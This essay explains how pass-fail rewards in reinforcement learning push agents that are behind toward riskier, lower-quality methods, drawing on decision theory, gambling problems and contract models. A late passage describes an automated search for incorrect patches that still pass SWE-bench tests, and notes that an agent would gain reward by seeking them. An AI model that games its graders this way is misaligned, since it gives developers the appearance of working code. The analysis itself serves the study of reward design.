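# Pass-fail rewards and risk-taking by reinforcement learners that are behind

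## Pass-fail rewards and what it means to be behind

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the agent so that high scores become more common. Often the score is 1 if the result clears some fixed mark and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this a binary or success-only reward, or more plainly a pass-fail reward. With a pass-fail reward, an agent that will probably fail can raise its expected score by switching to a riskier method, even when that method gives worse results on average. Economists know of a similar pattern among holders of stock options and owners of insolvent firms.

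Suppose an agent has a few minutes left to repair a bug. When it finishes, a script will run forty unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour), and the agent will earn 1 if all forty pass and 0 otherwise. It can patch the bug carefully, which will almost surely leave one test failing because the cause of that failure is too complicated to fix in time. Or it can rewrite the whole module (the file or group of files containing the bug), which might fix everything but might also break working functions. Suppose the careful patch has a one in fifty chance of passing all forty tests, while the rewrite has a one in five chance and otherwise leaves half the tests failing.

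A human reviewer would prefer the patch, which passes about 39 tests on average, compared with 24 for the rewrite. But the rewrite earns ten times as much reward on average.

### What the agent maximises

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares the learner to a child on a bicycle who is never told the correct angle for the handlebars, but falls off, adjusts, and falls off less. The learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible actions. An episode is one run from start to finish, which here means one attempt at one bug.

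The agent's objective is the total reward over the episode, so a sensible policy may give up reward now for more later. In Bista's example, a drone serving as a flying phone mast leaves a busy district to recharge before its battery dies. The coding agent's case is simpler because its only reward arrives at the end. Training pushes the policy towards a higher expected reward, which is the average reward over all the ways the episode might go, weighted by their probability.

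Underneath the reward lies something the reward measures only crudely. One repair can be better than another in correctness, efficiency, security or readability, the goals that *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than fifty papers, lists as the raw material of software rewards. Call that underlying scale quality, whether or not anyone measures it. If $Q$ is the quality of the result and $m$ the pass mark, the reward is

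$$R = 1 \text{ if } Q \ge m, \qquad R = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the bug example, the number of tests passed is a convenient but imperfect measure of quality. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CodeLift* that one hard test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same behaviour, so a worse patch can pass more tests.

A pass-fail reward depends only on whether a result reaches the threshold, not on how far above or below it the result falls. Xu and colleagues write the usual reward for coding agents as a product of the individual test results, each 0 or 1, so a single failure makes the whole reward zero. A patch that fixes most of the bug therefore earns the same reward as one that breaks working code. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) observe in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that the objective gives no reason to improve a result further once it has crossed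 the threshold. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of this point, in which a policy that produces one valid answer every time scores the same as a policy that spreads its outputs over all the valid answers.

### Risk in reward and risk in quality

With only two possible rewards, the average is easy to work out:

$$E[R] = 1 \cdot P(Q \ge m) + 0 \cdot P(Q < m) = P(Q \ge m).$$

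With a pass-fail reward, the expected reward is the chance of passing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same identity for questions with one correct answer. In *R2L*, Farhi (2025) starts instead from the goal of maximising the probability that an agent's total return reaches some threshold. He adds the return the agent still needs to its state, then gives it a reward of 1 for reaching the threshold and 0 for every step before that. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the resulting problem, and their solution also solves the original one.

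*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) adopts the definition from economics that a risk-neutral agent picks the option with the highest expected reward. A risk-averse agent accepts a lower expected reward for more certainty, and a risk-seeking agent prefers a less certain option that might give a high reward, which economists consider irrational. The agent that rewrites the module is risk-neutral because it chose an expected reward of 0.20 over one of 0.02. Measured in tests passed, the same choice looks reckless, because the agent gave up fifteen tests on average and accepted a very wide spread of results. Both descriptions are correct, but they measure risk on different scales, and most confusion about this subject comes from switching between the two.

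The distinction matters in practice because the obvious remedy, making the agent more cautious about its reward, mostly does nothing when the reward is pass-fail. Ramasubramanian and colleagues note that the distribution of a binary reward depends only on the probability of success, so a 20 per cent chance of a 1 carries the same risk however the agent gets it. Any agent that prefers 1 to 0 and ranks gambles by their expected utility will rank these two options in the same order as a risk-neutral agent, however cautious it is. Farhi lists several formulas that engineers use to build in caution. Entropic risk, an exponential average that gives more weight to bad outcomes, leaves the ranking unchanged. Another formula subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, and it can reverse the ranking. With a multiple of 2, the careful patch scores about −0.02 and the rewrite −0.12, so the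 agent picks the patch. But failing on purpose scores 0, which is higher than both, and the agent prefers the patch only because it is closer to certain failure.

A pass-fail grader gives 0 to both a near miss and a complete failure, which discards the information about what made the near miss better. No later processing of the zeros can recover it.

If the reward function is deterministic, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume, all the randomness in the reward comes from the policy. In the bug example, running the tests adds no randomness. The agent is gambling on its own work, because it can't know in advance whether the module it is about to write will be good.

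### Ahead, behind and variance-seeking

An agent is behind if it can expect to end below the pass mark by continuing with its safest method, and ahead if it can expect to end above it. Farhi's main application is to drivers who want to reach a destination within a time budget and care more about arriving on time than about the average length of the trip. Suppose the main road takes 35 minutes every day. A driver with a 40-minute budget is ahead, so she takes the main road and would turn down a road that was quicker on average but sometimes much slower. Farhi presents the objective as a way to make trips reliable, and it has that effect for this driver.

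If the only change is that she now has 30 minutes, the main road guarantees that she arrives late. She should instead take a shortcut that takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 70 on the others, even though it averages 45 minutes, ten more than the main road.

Whether an agent is behind thus depends on the pass mark, its current position and the methods still available to it, and is a poor guide to the absolute quality of its work. The coding agent is behind with 39 of 40 tests passing, while an agent with a far worse program could be comfortably ahead if its pass mark were far lower.

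Variance-seeking means choosing the action with the wider spread of quality, even if its average quality is somewhat lower. The word "seeking" slightly overstates this, because the agent benefits only from the part of the spread above the pass mark. Variance-seeking differs from exploration, which in reinforcement learning means trying uncertain actions to find out how good they are. An exploring agent gives up some reward now for knowledge it can use later. The driver with 30 minutes isn't exploring, because she would take the shortcut even if she never drove again.

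### Coin flips and the shape of a payoff

The general tool for this kind of question is the curve that turns a result into a payoff. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (2020) explains it with a gamble. A person has €10 and may flip a coin to win or lose €5. The flip keeps the average result at €10 and only adds spread, so the shape of the curve determines whether accepting it raises or lowers the average payoff.

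A concave curve bends downward, so each extra euro adds less than the one before. On the square root curve, for example, the flip is a bad deal because the square root of 10 is 3.16, while the square roots of 15 and 5 average 3.05. A convex curve bends upward. If the payoff is the square of the amount, the flip is a good deal because 10 squared is 100, while the squares of 15 and 5 average 125. The general rule is Jensen's inequality: spread around a fixed average never raises the expected payoff on a concave curve and never lowers it on a convex one.

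| Payoff curve | Keep €10 | Flip for €5 or €15 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root (concave) | 3.16 | 3.05 |
| Straight line | 10 | 10 |
| Square (convex) | 100 | 125 |
| Pass mark at €12 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pass mark at €8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pass mark at €20 | 0 | 0 |

A pass-fail reward is a step function of the score, so overall it is neither concave nor convex. Just below the pass mark, more spread in the possible scores helps if it makes passing possible, as it would under a convex reward. Just above the mark, spread hurts because it adds a risk of failing, as it would under a concave reward. Someone too far below to pass with a modest gamble can benefit only from a larger one.

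The step is an old idea in decision theory. *Utility-Probability Duality* calls it the aspiration utility function and connects it with the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1955 that people simplify their decisions by sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Often the decision-maker doesn't know the exact pass mark. Coding agents, for example, usually face hidden tests, so they have to guess how good a patch must be. *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* (LiCalzi, 1998) shows that the payoff of a result then becomes the probability that the unknown mark lies at or below it, which turns the step into a smooth rising curve. If one value of the mark is the most likely and other values become less likely with distance from it, the curve is convex below that value and concave above it. An agent that expects to score well below the most likely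 mark will then prefer some spread in its results, even though it doesn't know exactly where the mark is.

LiCalzi also proved that choosing by the chance of meeting an uncertain target is equivalent to maximising expected utility, provided the target doesn't depend on the choice. He used this to explain why people might gamble when facing losses, though he conceded that the experimental evidence for such gambling was weaker than for other human quirks. The proof also means that explaining the behaviour of pass-fail agents requires no special psychology or error of reasoning.

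### Why anyone rewards this way

Pass-fail rewards are popular despite discarding so much information, partly because of the drawbacks of the alternative. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical book on training language models, distinguishes training against a learned judge, a second model that imitates human taste, from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. A program takes little compute to run, returns the same verdict each time, and avoids disputes over style. This suits software especially well, since code either runs and passes or doesn't. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward the conventional approach.

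Some programs give partial credit, but then someone has to decide how much credit a partial repair deserves, a decision that a single pass-fail mark avoids. Simple rules, such as rewarding the share of tests passed, create problems of their own.

Students have long known to guess on exams that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that popular tests of language models reward guessing in the same way. Of the evaluations it reviews, only WildBench gives even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. On the others, a confident falsehood and an "I don't know" both earn zero, although a reader would much rather have the second.

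A bad guess in an exam does little damage, but an agent that is behind may be able to take far more drastic actions. Under what conditions does an action that is worse on average get the agent more reward, and do the rewards developers use in training meet those conditions? Where they do, does training produce agents that gamble?

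## Why a pass mark favours the less certain action

Consider an agent with a single choice between two methods. Each method's results vary from one attempt to the next, and the simplest description of that variation is the normal distribution, or bell curve, which takes only two numbers. The mean $\mu$ is the average quality. The spread $\sigma$, which statisticians call the standard deviation, is a typical distance from the mean, and about two thirds of results fall within one spread of it. Write $T$ for the pass mark (until now $m$). The chance of passing is

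$$P(Q \ge T) = 1 - \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{T-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point $z$ spreads above its mean. So $z$ is the agent's shortfall, counted in spreads, and the smaller it is, the better the chance.

If an agent's scores follow a bell curve with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, its chance of reaching the pass mark $T$ rises as $z=(T-\mu)/\sigma$ falls. The agent can always lower $z$ by raising its average. If the average is below the mark, widening the spread also lowers $z$, because a shortfall of ten points is two spreads when the spread is 5 and less than one when the spread is 15. If the average is above the mark, $z$ is negative, and a wider spread moves it towards zero and makes failure more likely. If the average equals the mark, the chance of passing is 50 per cent whatever the spread. The chance of passing changes with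 the spread at the rate $\varphi(z)(T-\mu)/\sigma^2$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. Since $\varphi$ is always positive, a wider spread helps exactly when the average is below the mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and scores are normally distributed. The careful method has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, so its mean is two standard deviations below the pass mark and it passes 2.3 per cent of the time. The bold method has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15, so its mean is only one standard deviation below and it passes 15.9 per cent of the time. The bold method scores five points lower on average but is about seven times as likely to pass. On an easier task that raises both means by 20, the careful method passes 97.7 per cent of the time and the bold one 63.1 per cent.

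| Careful mean | Bold mean | Careful passes | Bold passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35 | under 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 45 | under 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 60 | 55 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 67.5 | 62.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 70 | 65 | 50.0% | 36.9% |
| 80 | 75 | 97.7% | 63.1% |

The switch comes at a careful mean of 67.5, a little below the mark, because the extra spread has to pay for the five points it costs. In general, if the careful method falls $d$ points short with spread $\sigma_1$, a bold method with spread $\sigma_2$ that costs $c$ points of average quality passes more often when

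$$c < d\left(\frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} - 1\right).$$

If the careful method averages 10 points below the pass mark and the bold method's scores are three times as spread out, the bold method can average up to 20 points less than the careful one and still pass at least as often. Its average could therefore drop from 55 to 40 before it lost its advantage.

The limit grows with the shortfall, so an agent further behind will give up more average quality for the same widening of the spread. But its gain from doing so eventually shrinks. The bold method's advantage peaks at about 14 percentage points, when the careful mean is near 61, and is down to one point at a careful mean of 40. Biologists have found a similar pattern in foraging. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes how yellow-eyed juncos, small birds choosing between a steady feeder and a fluctuating one with the same average,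 preferred the fluctuating one when short of energy and the steady one when well fed. A later reformulation of that rule predicts that the preference fades at both extremes.

*Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (Skinner, 2011) applies the same algebra to a basketball team that makes half of its two-point shots and 30 per cent of its three-pointers. Shooting only threes lowers its average score by 10 per cent but raises the variance (the square of the spread) by about 90 per cent. Against an opponent that makes 55 per cent of its twos, the team should switch to threes when it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, or roughly four points with ten possessions to go.

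People respond to a pass mark much as the formula predicts. In the experiments in *Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests*, subjects chose between groups of customers with equal average sales but different variance, under a high or a low sales quota. With only a few exceptions, they chose the riskier customers when the quota was high and the safer ones when it was low. The paper attributes this to the jump in pay at the quota rather than to a taste for risk.

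### A straight line over the step

If an agent's scores follow a bell curve with a mean below the pass mark, widening the curve raises its chance of passing but never to 50 per cent, because the curve is symmetric. An agent that can also choose the shape of the distribution can have a much higher chance.

The pass-fail reward is 0 for quality below 70 and 1 for quality of 70 or more, so it is neither convex nor concave as a function of quality. Its concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below it, rises in a straight line from 0 at a quality of 0 to 1 at a quality of 70, then stays at 1. At a quality of 60, the envelope's height is 60/70, or about 0.86.

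A gamble can reach any point on a straight line between two points of a graph. Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two ends, and a gamble with those weights earns exactly that average. For example, suppose the careful method always scored 60 and so never passed. The agent could switch to a method that scores 70 six times out of seven and 0 the seventh time. Its average score would still be 60, but it would pass 86 per cent of the time.

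No other gamble with the same average has a higher chance of passing. A pass requires a quality of at least 70, and a failure can't score below 0, so the average must be at least 70 times the chance of passing. Since the average is 60, that chance can't exceed 6/7.

The best gamble usually scores exactly the pass mark and occasionally scores far below it, so a developer who looked at only a few results might think the agent was unusually steady. For a given average, the chance of passing rises as the worst possible result gets lower. If the worst result were −30 instead of 0, an agent averaging 60 could pass nine times out of ten.

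### Gambles that cost nothing

Under any reward rule, an agent that can make its quality more variable without lowering the average has a reason to gamble wherever the reward lies below its concave envelope. Only a reward that is concave in quality equals its envelope everywhere, so only a concave reward removes the reason to gamble at every quality level.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) builds the test into a model of employment. An employer offers a contract that sets pay according to final output and limits what the worker can lose. The worker decides how hard to work, then privately sees how the work is turning out, which depends on effort and luck. The worker may then freely swap that result for any gamble with the same average. The employer sees only the final output. In one example, a chief executive sees that the quarter's earnings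 will miss a target and cuts maintenance or research to meet it, at the risk of something worse later.

Wherever a contract pays less than its concave envelope, the worker gambles, which raises average pay to the envelope. The employer can instead pay the envelope directly. That costs no more on average, removes the reason to gamble, and is strictly better for the employer if either side dislikes risk. So the best contract makes the worker's utility (the value the worker puts on the pay) concave in output.

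Barron and colleagues show that if the worker cares only about average pay, as an ordinary reinforcement learner cares only about average reward, the best contract is a straight line, with the same extra pay for every extra unit of output. The employer would prefer to save the money for very high output, which is the strongest evidence of hard work. But such a contract bends upward, and the worker would gamble on a freak result instead of working harder. The straight line puts as much of the pay on high output as possible without encouraging gambles.

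The gambles in this model leave average output unchanged, so an employer who cares only about the average is no worse off. A developer is worse off if the agent's gamble also lowers average quality, as the bold method does, or if a rare disaster does more harm than several small successes do good.

Rewards of 0 and 1 can meet the concavity test if there is no fixed pass mark. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) describes a way to turn a score between 0 and 1 into a pass or a fail at random, with the score as the chance of a pass. A method that averages 60 out of 100 then passes 60 per cent of the time, however widely its scores vary, and one that averages 55 passes 55 per cent of the time. The careful method is therefore the better choice whether the agent is ahead or behind, because it has the higher average.

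A fixed pass mark can favour the less certain action even when results don't follow a bell curve. Russo compares one reliable option, whose results average 0.9 and stay close to it, with 99 volatile ones that average 0.5 and mostly land near 0 or 1. A moderately high mark helps a learner that imitates its own successes, because the reliable option passes far more often than the others. If the mark is too high, the learner starts to favour volatile options and its average result falls. At a mark of 0.99, the reliable option passes about 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for a typical volatile one.

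Palomino and Prat (2002) nonetheless defend the fixed mark in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*. They study fund managers who can control the riskiness of a portfolio, and conclude that under general conditions the best contract is in effect a pass-fail reward, paying a fixed sum if the return is above a threshold.

The disagreement comes mostly from the gambles each model allows. Palomino and Prat let the manager choose only from a limited family of distributions, whereas the worker in the model of Barron and colleagues can construct any gamble with the right average. An agent that can write and run arbitrary code has many gambles available, but probably not all of them, since it can't simply choose one with a one-in-seven chance of ruin and a sure pass the rest of the time. The concavity test is therefore more reliable for ruling out a problem than for predicting one.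 A concave reward gives the agent no reason to add spread, while a reward that fails the test creates a problem only if the agent has a suitable gamble to take.

### What has to be true of the agent

The incentive affects a real agent only if a riskier method exists, that method doesn't lower average quality too much, the agent has some idea of its odds of passing, and nothing besides passing matters much.

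Riskier options aren't always available. Skinner notes that the shots of nearly every professional basketball player look statistically independent, so a weak team can't rely on streaky shooters to make its score more variable. It can do that only by taking shots worth more points or by changing the number of plays.

A method with more spread is not always more likely to reach the mark. Skinner gives an American football team three plays: a run that gains 3 yards 90 per cent of the time, a short pass that gains 10 yards 25 per cent of the time, and a long pass that gains 50 yards 2 per cent of the time. With one play left and eight yards to go, the team should throw the short pass. The long pass has the widest spread, and the bell-curve formula wrongly ranks it first because the results of a play that nearly always gains nothing do not follow a bell curve.

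A pass-fail agent can accept a large loss in average quality to take a riskier action. The limit in the running example was 20 points out of 100, and the agent that rewrote the module gave up 15 tests out of 40. A penalty that falls on the agent itself has a different effect. Barron and colleagues extend their model to workers who bear a personal penalty for gambling, which rises with the spread, and find that the best contract can then curve upward somewhat without leading workers to gamble. A developer could in principle use this by penalising an agent for risky actions, but would first have to recognise which actions are risky.

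Whether agents can judge their odds is the most doubtful of the four. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model had solved each of 100 difficult coding tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77 per cent for patches that worked 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.2-Codex's averaged 73 per cent against a true 35. Estimates made partway through a task usually fell as the work went on, but they fell about as much for attempts that would succeed as for those that would fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the reasoning models it tested were no better than other models at predicting their success on coding tasks.

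Overconfidence makes an agent favour the careful method. If the agent at 60 believes that both methods average 15 points more than they really do, it expects to pass 84 per cent of the time with the careful one and 50 per cent with the bold one. It therefore sticks with the careful method, but actually passes only 2.3 per cent of the time.

Training can improve this judgement. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small language model for stating, at each step of a simulated household task, a probability of success that matched how the task turned out. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising a hard task is enough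 for an agent to choose a bold method at the outset. Switching halfway because an attempt is going badly requires telling good attempts from bad ones, which the training improved less.

An agent may not need to explicitly estimate its chances of passing. If bold attempts pass more often than cautious ones on tasks that look hard, reinforcement learning will make bold attempts more common on such tasks.

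Many rewards include something besides a pass, which weakens the incentive to take risks but may not remove it. Suppose the developer adds partial credit in proportion to quality, worth $w$ for a perfect 100. The careful method now earns $0.023 + 0.60w$ on average and the bold one $0.159 + 0.55w$. The bold method stays ahead until $w$ reaches about 2.7 times the value of a pass. Partial credit narrows the gap slowly because the two methods differ by only five points in average quality.

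### A grader that makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the grader measures quality exactly. Suppose instead that its measurement of each result has a random error with a spread of 20. The squares of independent spreads add, so the measured results have a spread of $\sqrt{5^2 + 20^2}$, or about 20.6, for the careful method and $\sqrt{15^2 + 20^2} = 25$ for the bold one. The careful method passes 31.4 per cent of the time and the bold one 27.4 per cent, so the agent that is ten points behind now does better by being careful.

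A noisy grader already adds enough luck that the agent gains little by adding its own. In Skinner's formula, the opponent's variance appears where the grader's error does here, so an underdog facing an erratic opponent also has less reason to gamble. In the running example, the incentive to gamble disappears once the spread of the grader's error exceeds about 11.6.

Noise in the grading weakens the agent's incentive to take risks but does not remove it. Under the noisy grader, the agent would give up at most about 2 points of average quality to use the bold method, down from 20. If the bold method had no loss in average quality and averaged 60, it would pass 34.5 per cent of the time and still be the better choice. Even with the full five-point loss, it is the better choice once the careful method's mean falls below about 46.5. Average reward is now an S-shaped function of quality, as it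 is with an unknown pass mark, and is still not concave. Consistent with this, Barron and colleagues find that the best contract is still linear when workers gamble before some of the randomness is resolved.

Graders can also err in a way that leaves the incentive almost intact. A reading error helps near misses more than disasters, because a result of 69 needs only a small error to pass and a result of 10 needs an enormous one. A grader that flips its verdicts at random treats them alike. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, write the average reward for a response as

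$$E[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*,$$

where $r^*$ is the correct verdict (1 or 0), $\tilde r$ the verdict the grader gives, $\rho^+$ the rate at which it passes bad work and $\rho^-$ the rate at which it fails good work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models errors in coding rewards with the same two rates. Such flips shift and shrink the reward but leave every method in the same order, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

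Gupta and Joshi cite a language model that, when used to grade mathematics answers, passed 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and failed 16.2 per cent of right ones. At those rates the careful method would earn 0.347 on average and the bold one 0.416. The bold method still earns more, but the gap is half what it was with a perfect grader, which may slow learning.

Whether a real grader's mistakes discourage gambling therefore depends on which failures it passes. Small sets of unit tests probably favour near misses, since a program with one obscure fault is more likely to pass than one that crashes at once. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3 per cent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, according to Gupta and Joshi, although about half of those programs were correct on inspection. An agent that expects near misses to pass occasionally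 gives up that chance if it discards its work.

An agent can learn to trigger some grading mistakes, however. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that searched for incorrect patches able to pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. It found one for 18.4 per cent of the sampled tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5 per cent when it could keep trying. An agent with similar odds would do better to look for such a patch than to use the bold method, which passes 15.9 per cent of the time with an accurate grader. But an agent that passes 97.7 per cent of the time by careful work would have no reason to look for one.

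## Time left and the odds of ordinary progress

The agent ten points below the pass mark chose once between the careful method and the bold one and had to accept the result. Most agents work in many steps and can see at least some of their progress before each one. They can start carefully and save the bold method for later, and a low score halfway through may not be a problem.

### Bold play and timid play

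A gambler has 25 coins and needs 100. On each round she stakes as many of her coins as she likes, and either wins the same number or loses them. She stops when she reaches 100 or runs out. The reward is 1 for reaching 100 and 0 otherwise. This is the gambler's problem, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) solve it exactly in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*.

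In *How to Gamble If You Must*, Siegrist explains the theory from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage's 1965 book of the same title. He compares timid play, in which a gambler stakes one coin on every round, with bold play, in which she stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

From 25 coins, bold play succeeds only if she wins twice running, first to 50 and then to 100. If she wins each round with probability $p$, her chance is $p^2$, which is 16 per cent when $p$ is 40 per cent. For timid play from $x$ coins towards a goal of $a$, with $q = 1 - p$, the chance is

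$$\frac{(q/p)^x - 1}{(q/p)^a - 1}.$$

When $p$ is 40 per cent, $q/p$ is 1.5. The numerator is then about 25,000 and the denominator about $4 \times 10^{17}$, so timid play succeeds about 6 times in $10^{14}$ attempts. When $p$ is 60 per cent, timid play succeeds 99.996 per cent of the time and bold play 36 per cent.

| Chance of winning a round | Strategy | Average number of rounds | Average total staked | Chance of reaching 100 |
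|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Bold | 1.4 | 45 | 16% |
| 40% | Timid | 125 | 125 | 6 in $10^{14}$ |
| 60% | Bold | 1.6 | 55 | 36% |
| 60% | Timid | 375 | 375 | 99.996% |

Siegrist proves that no strategy beats bold play when the odds of each round are even or worse. If the house sets a minimum stake of one coin, no strategy beats timid play when the odds are even or better.

The reason is in the column for the total staked. The game ends at either 0 or 100, so her chance of success is her average final holding divided by 100. At 40 per cent, each coin she stakes loses a fifth of a coin on average. Bold play stakes 45 coins on average, so she loses 9 of her 25 and keeps 16. Timid play stakes 125 coins, a few at a time, and loses practically all 25. As Wang and colleagues put it, a gambler facing bad odds wants to finish with as little staked as possible. At 60 per cent, each staked coin earns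 a fifth of a coin on average, so she wants to stake as many as she can before the game ends, and small stakes keep her playing for an average of 375 rounds.

At exactly even odds, her average stays at 25 whatever she does, and her chance of passing stays at 25 percent. This is the same limit as in the one-choice case, the average divided by the pass mark. Bad odds push her chance below that limit, and good odds raise the limit by raising the average.

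Being close to the target doesn't make caution right either. Suppose she already has 90 of the 100 coins she needs and wins 40 per cent of rounds. Bold play gets her to 100 about 81 per cent of the time, and timid play 1.7 per cent. With one-coin stakes she has to play many more rounds, and she can expect to lose most of them.

Bold play is one of infinitely many best strategies at losing odds, and some of the others look cautious for a while. For example, a gambler with 51 coins who needs 100 can stake 49 and try to finish at once, or she can stake only 1. In the second strategy, she plays boldly with only the coins she has above 50, and stakes everything if she falls back to 50. Siegrist shows that both strategies give her the same chance of reaching 100. Someone watching a single round could therefore mistake the second strategy for a careful one.

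### Too few rounds

So far she has had as many rounds as she wanted. If she has only two, and wins each with probability 60 per cent, one-coin stakes get her to 27 at best. She can get from 25 to 100 only by doubling her coins twice, so she should stake everything both times, which gives her a 36 per cent chance of success.

The first few extra rounds help only a little. With four rounds, the gambler's best plan succeeds 38.9 per cent of the time. She stakes all 25 coins, and if she wins she stakes only 25 of her 50, so that after a loss she still has 25 coins and two rounds in which to double them twice. With 300 rounds, staking one coin at a time would bring her to about 85 coins on average, and she would reach 100 before the rounds ran out in only 22 per cent of attempts. Staking five coins at a time would raise that to 87 per cent. With no limit on rounds, one-coin stakes are nearly certain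 to work.

Over many steps, whether an agent is behind depends on a simple sum. Let $x$ be its position now, $g$ the average gain per step from its safest method, $n$ the number of steps left and $T$ the pass mark. The agent is behind if

$$x + gn < T.$$

At 60 per cent, one-coin stakes gain 0.2 coins a round, so a gambler with 25 coins is behind only if she has fewer than 375 rounds left. At 40 per cent $g$ is negative, and extra rounds make things worse. A low position therefore justifies gambling only if the agent also faces losing odds or has too little time. A coding agent with most of its tests failing should keep working normally if it has several hours left and usually fixes more than it breaks. The agent that had 39 of 40 tests passing was behind because it had just minutes to fix a complicated fault. The step limits that developers set in training determine how often agents fall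 behind for lack of time.

The sum is a rough guide near the boundary. With 400 rounds the gambler is slightly ahead, but she would still do better with five-coin stakes than with one-coin stakes. When the odds favor her, a larger stake also earns more on average, within limits. Someone who only wanted the highest average number of coins would stake everything on every round. The pass mark makes the gambler more careful than that when she has time to spare, because she has no use for a hundred-and-first coin. In the losing game she deliberately accepts a lower average, since she could keep her 25 coins by not playing but plays and ends with 16 on average.

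Many reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor, which acts as an implicit deadline by shrinking a reward by a fixed percentage for each step it takes to arrive. Suppose the reward shrinks by 1 per cent a round and the gambler wins 60 per cent of rounds. One-coin stakes still almost always succeed, but they take so long that they are worth only 0.03. Bold play is worth 0.35 and five-coin stakes 0.46. At losing odds, Wang and colleagues show that bold play is optimal for every discount factor.

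### Drift against spread

*Continuous-Time Red and Black* (Pestien and Sudderth, 1985) models a player who chooses, at every instant, the average speed $\mu$ at which her position moves and the spread $\sigma$ of its random movement. With no deadline, she has the best chance of reaching the goal if she makes $\mu/\sigma^2$ as large as possible.

A stake of $s$ coins with a 40 per cent chance of winning has $\mu = -0.2s$ and $\sigma^2$ close to $s^2$, so the ratio $\mu/\sigma^2$ is about $-0.2/s$. Larger stakes raise this ratio toward zero, so the rule favours bold play. At 60 per cent the ratio is about $+0.2/s$, and the rule favours timid play because smaller stakes raise it.

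Sudderth and Weerasinghe (1989), in *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time*, added a deadline. If a single choice maximizes both $\sigma$ and $\mu/\sigma^2$, that choice is the best one. When the odds are against the gambler, the largest stake maximizes both, so bold play remains optimal however little time she has. When the odds favor her, a smaller stake gives a higher $\mu/\sigma^2$ but a lower $\sigma$, so the best stake depends on how much time is left.

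Bold play isn't always optimal, even at losing odds. In *On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems*, Yao (2007) proves that bold play is optimal with limited playing time if the bet wins at most half the time and pays at most even money, but that it can fail to be optimal otherwise. The proof of optimality therefore doesn't cover long shots, which win rarely and pay several times the stake. I suspect many risky methods open to a coding agent are closer to long shots, where taking risks is still mathematically favoured but staking everything at once need not be optimal.

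### A football team a goal down

In the gambler's problem, the gambler can't win without betting. *Thresholded Rewards* (McMillen and Veloso, 2007) studies a case in which a safe option is always available and the risky one loses on average whenever it is chosen. Its example is a simplified football match between teams of robots, in which a team picks one of three plays at each step.

| Play | Chance of scoring | Chance of conceding | Average change in goal difference |
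|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Offensive | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Defensive | 1% | 2% | −0.01 |

The reward at the end of the match is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, which makes it a pass-fail reward with an intermediate value for draws. A team maximizing its average goal difference would choose the balanced play every time. Over 120 steps, it would win 44.2 per cent of matches, lose the same percentage and draw the rest.

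To find the best policy, McMillen and Veloso include the time left and the current goal difference in the state, then work backwards from the last step. At that step, a team one goal down should attack, because it equalises 25 per cent of the time with the offensive play and 5 per cent with the balanced one. It will concede half the time if it attacks, but a two-goal defeat gives the same reward of −1 as a one-goal defeat. A team one goal up should defend, because it then concedes an equaliser only 2 per cent of the time.

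The full policy wins about 50 per cent of matches, loses 35 and draws 15. The team attacks when its deficit reaches a threshold, which shrinks as the match goes on. Once the deficit is larger than the number of steps left, the choice of play no longer matters. McMillen and Veloso also found a gain across 5,000 randomly generated matches in which the team was less likely to score than its opponent whatever play it chose. Maximising the reward itself gave an average reward of 0.20, compared with −0.07 for maximising goal difference.

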